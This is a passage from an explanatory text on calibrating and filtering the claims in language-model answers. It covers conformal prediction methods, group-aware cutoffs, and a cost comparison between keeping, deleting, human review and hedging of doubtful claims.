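Higher targets require removing more claims. If 12 claims remain and errors are independent, each claim must be about 99% likely to be true for there to be a 90% chance that all of them are. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions with a 90% target. They used Mohri and Hashimoto's score, the share of new samples that contain a claim, with a cutoff that depends on the prompt, as described below. The filter kept only 24% of the claims on average.

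### Refining the cutoff

Cherian and colleagues changed three parts of the procedure. One change was to combine four confidence scores, using weights learned to keep as many claims as possible after filtering. This raised the share of claims kept on the medical questions from 24% to 39% at the same 90% target.

They also let the target vary between prompts. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, meeting a 90% target required deleting almost the whole answer. With a variable target, their method kept nearly all of it and reported a 63% chance that what remained contained no false claims. The system learns on separate data which target will keep at least 70% of the claims. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates of answers without false claims. But GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a claim false if it found no support for it in a reference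 answer. Another language model had written many of the reference answers, so the 63% does not reflect a doctor's judgement of the advice.

Finally, they replaced the single cutoff with one that depends on the prompt. They fit it by quantile regression, which, for a 10% error target, penalizes a cutoff that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The best constant cutoff under this penalty is the 90th percentile of the calibration cutoffs, and adding group terms gives each group its own 90th percentile.

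In a test on biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by Wikipedia page views, the single cutoff failed more often for little-known people. The adjusted version kept error rates close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about little-known people and fewer about famous ones. The filter had to allow up to three false claims per biography to keep a useful amount of text.

Liu and Wu found the same weakness with their groups. Conformal methods met their targets almost exactly overall, but in some settings missed them by an average of 0.1 within groups. Group-aware versions reduced these errors, but by less than group-aware calibration reduced errors in claim probabilities.

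All these methods judge each claim separately against a reference, which suits biographies better than arguments. If a filter deletes "*x* = 3" from a solution and keeps "so 2*x* = 6", the remaining step is true but no longer follows from anything. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the conformal method to reasoning, where each remaining step must also follow from what comes before it.

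### Choosing what to do with a doubtful claim

A calibrated probability lets a system compare the costs of its options. Suppose that leaving a false claim in an answer does four times as much harm as deleting a true one, and that having a person check a claim costs 0.4 on the same scale and always gives the right verdict. For a claim with a probability *p* of being true:

| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when |
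|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim | 4(1 − *p*) | *p* is above 0.9 |
| Send it to a person | 0.4 | *p* is between 0.4 and 0.9 |
| Delete it | *p* | *p* is below 0.4 |

With the Platt-scaled scores, the system would keep Madonna's birthplace and send the other four claims to a person. If nobody is available to check, keeping a claim has a lower expected loss than deleting it whenever *p* is above 0.8, so the system would keep the Golden Globe claim, whose *p* is 0.81. It would delete that claim if it used the raw score of 0.55 as the probability. An automatic search can replace the person if the expected loss from checking includes the search's errors.

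Bouchard and colleagues tested deleting claims without a guarantee. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 original claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 false ones and 27 of the 72 true ones. Gains varied across the other models and questions, but filtering helped in all ten combinations. When a graph method supplies the scores, the rewritten answer can also include well-supported claims from the other samples, which replaces some of the lost content.

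About one claim in ten was still false after filtering, and these were the false claims with the highest confidence scores. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the filtered text also sounds more certain, because it has lost the doubtful claims that might have made a reader cautious, but they did not test this on readers. Their software returns the filtered text along with the original answer and the score of every claim, including the deleted ones. Liu and Wang's CURE deletes the low-scoring claims and prints the model's confidence beside each one that remains.

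Highlighting keeps all the content and leaves the decision to the reader, but this can mean a lot of checking. By the same figures, if a system highlighted the lower-scoring half of the claims in those biographies, 27 of every 50 highlighted claims would be true. A reader who checked several in a row and found no errors might well start to ignore the highlighting. Highlighting fewer claims would make each highlighted claim more likely to be false, but would miss more errors.

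Hedging puts the doubt into the sentence. The prompt Bouchard and colleagues used to obtain stated confidence lists six phrases, including "fairly possible" for 60% and "very good chance" for 80%. A system could use such a scale in reverse to convert probabilities into phrases, and write that there is a very good chance that Madonna has won a Golden Globe. The wording would be accurate only if the probability behind it were calibrated. With the scores above, the system would call both the true claim about her philanthropic work and the false one about an Emmy "fairly possible".
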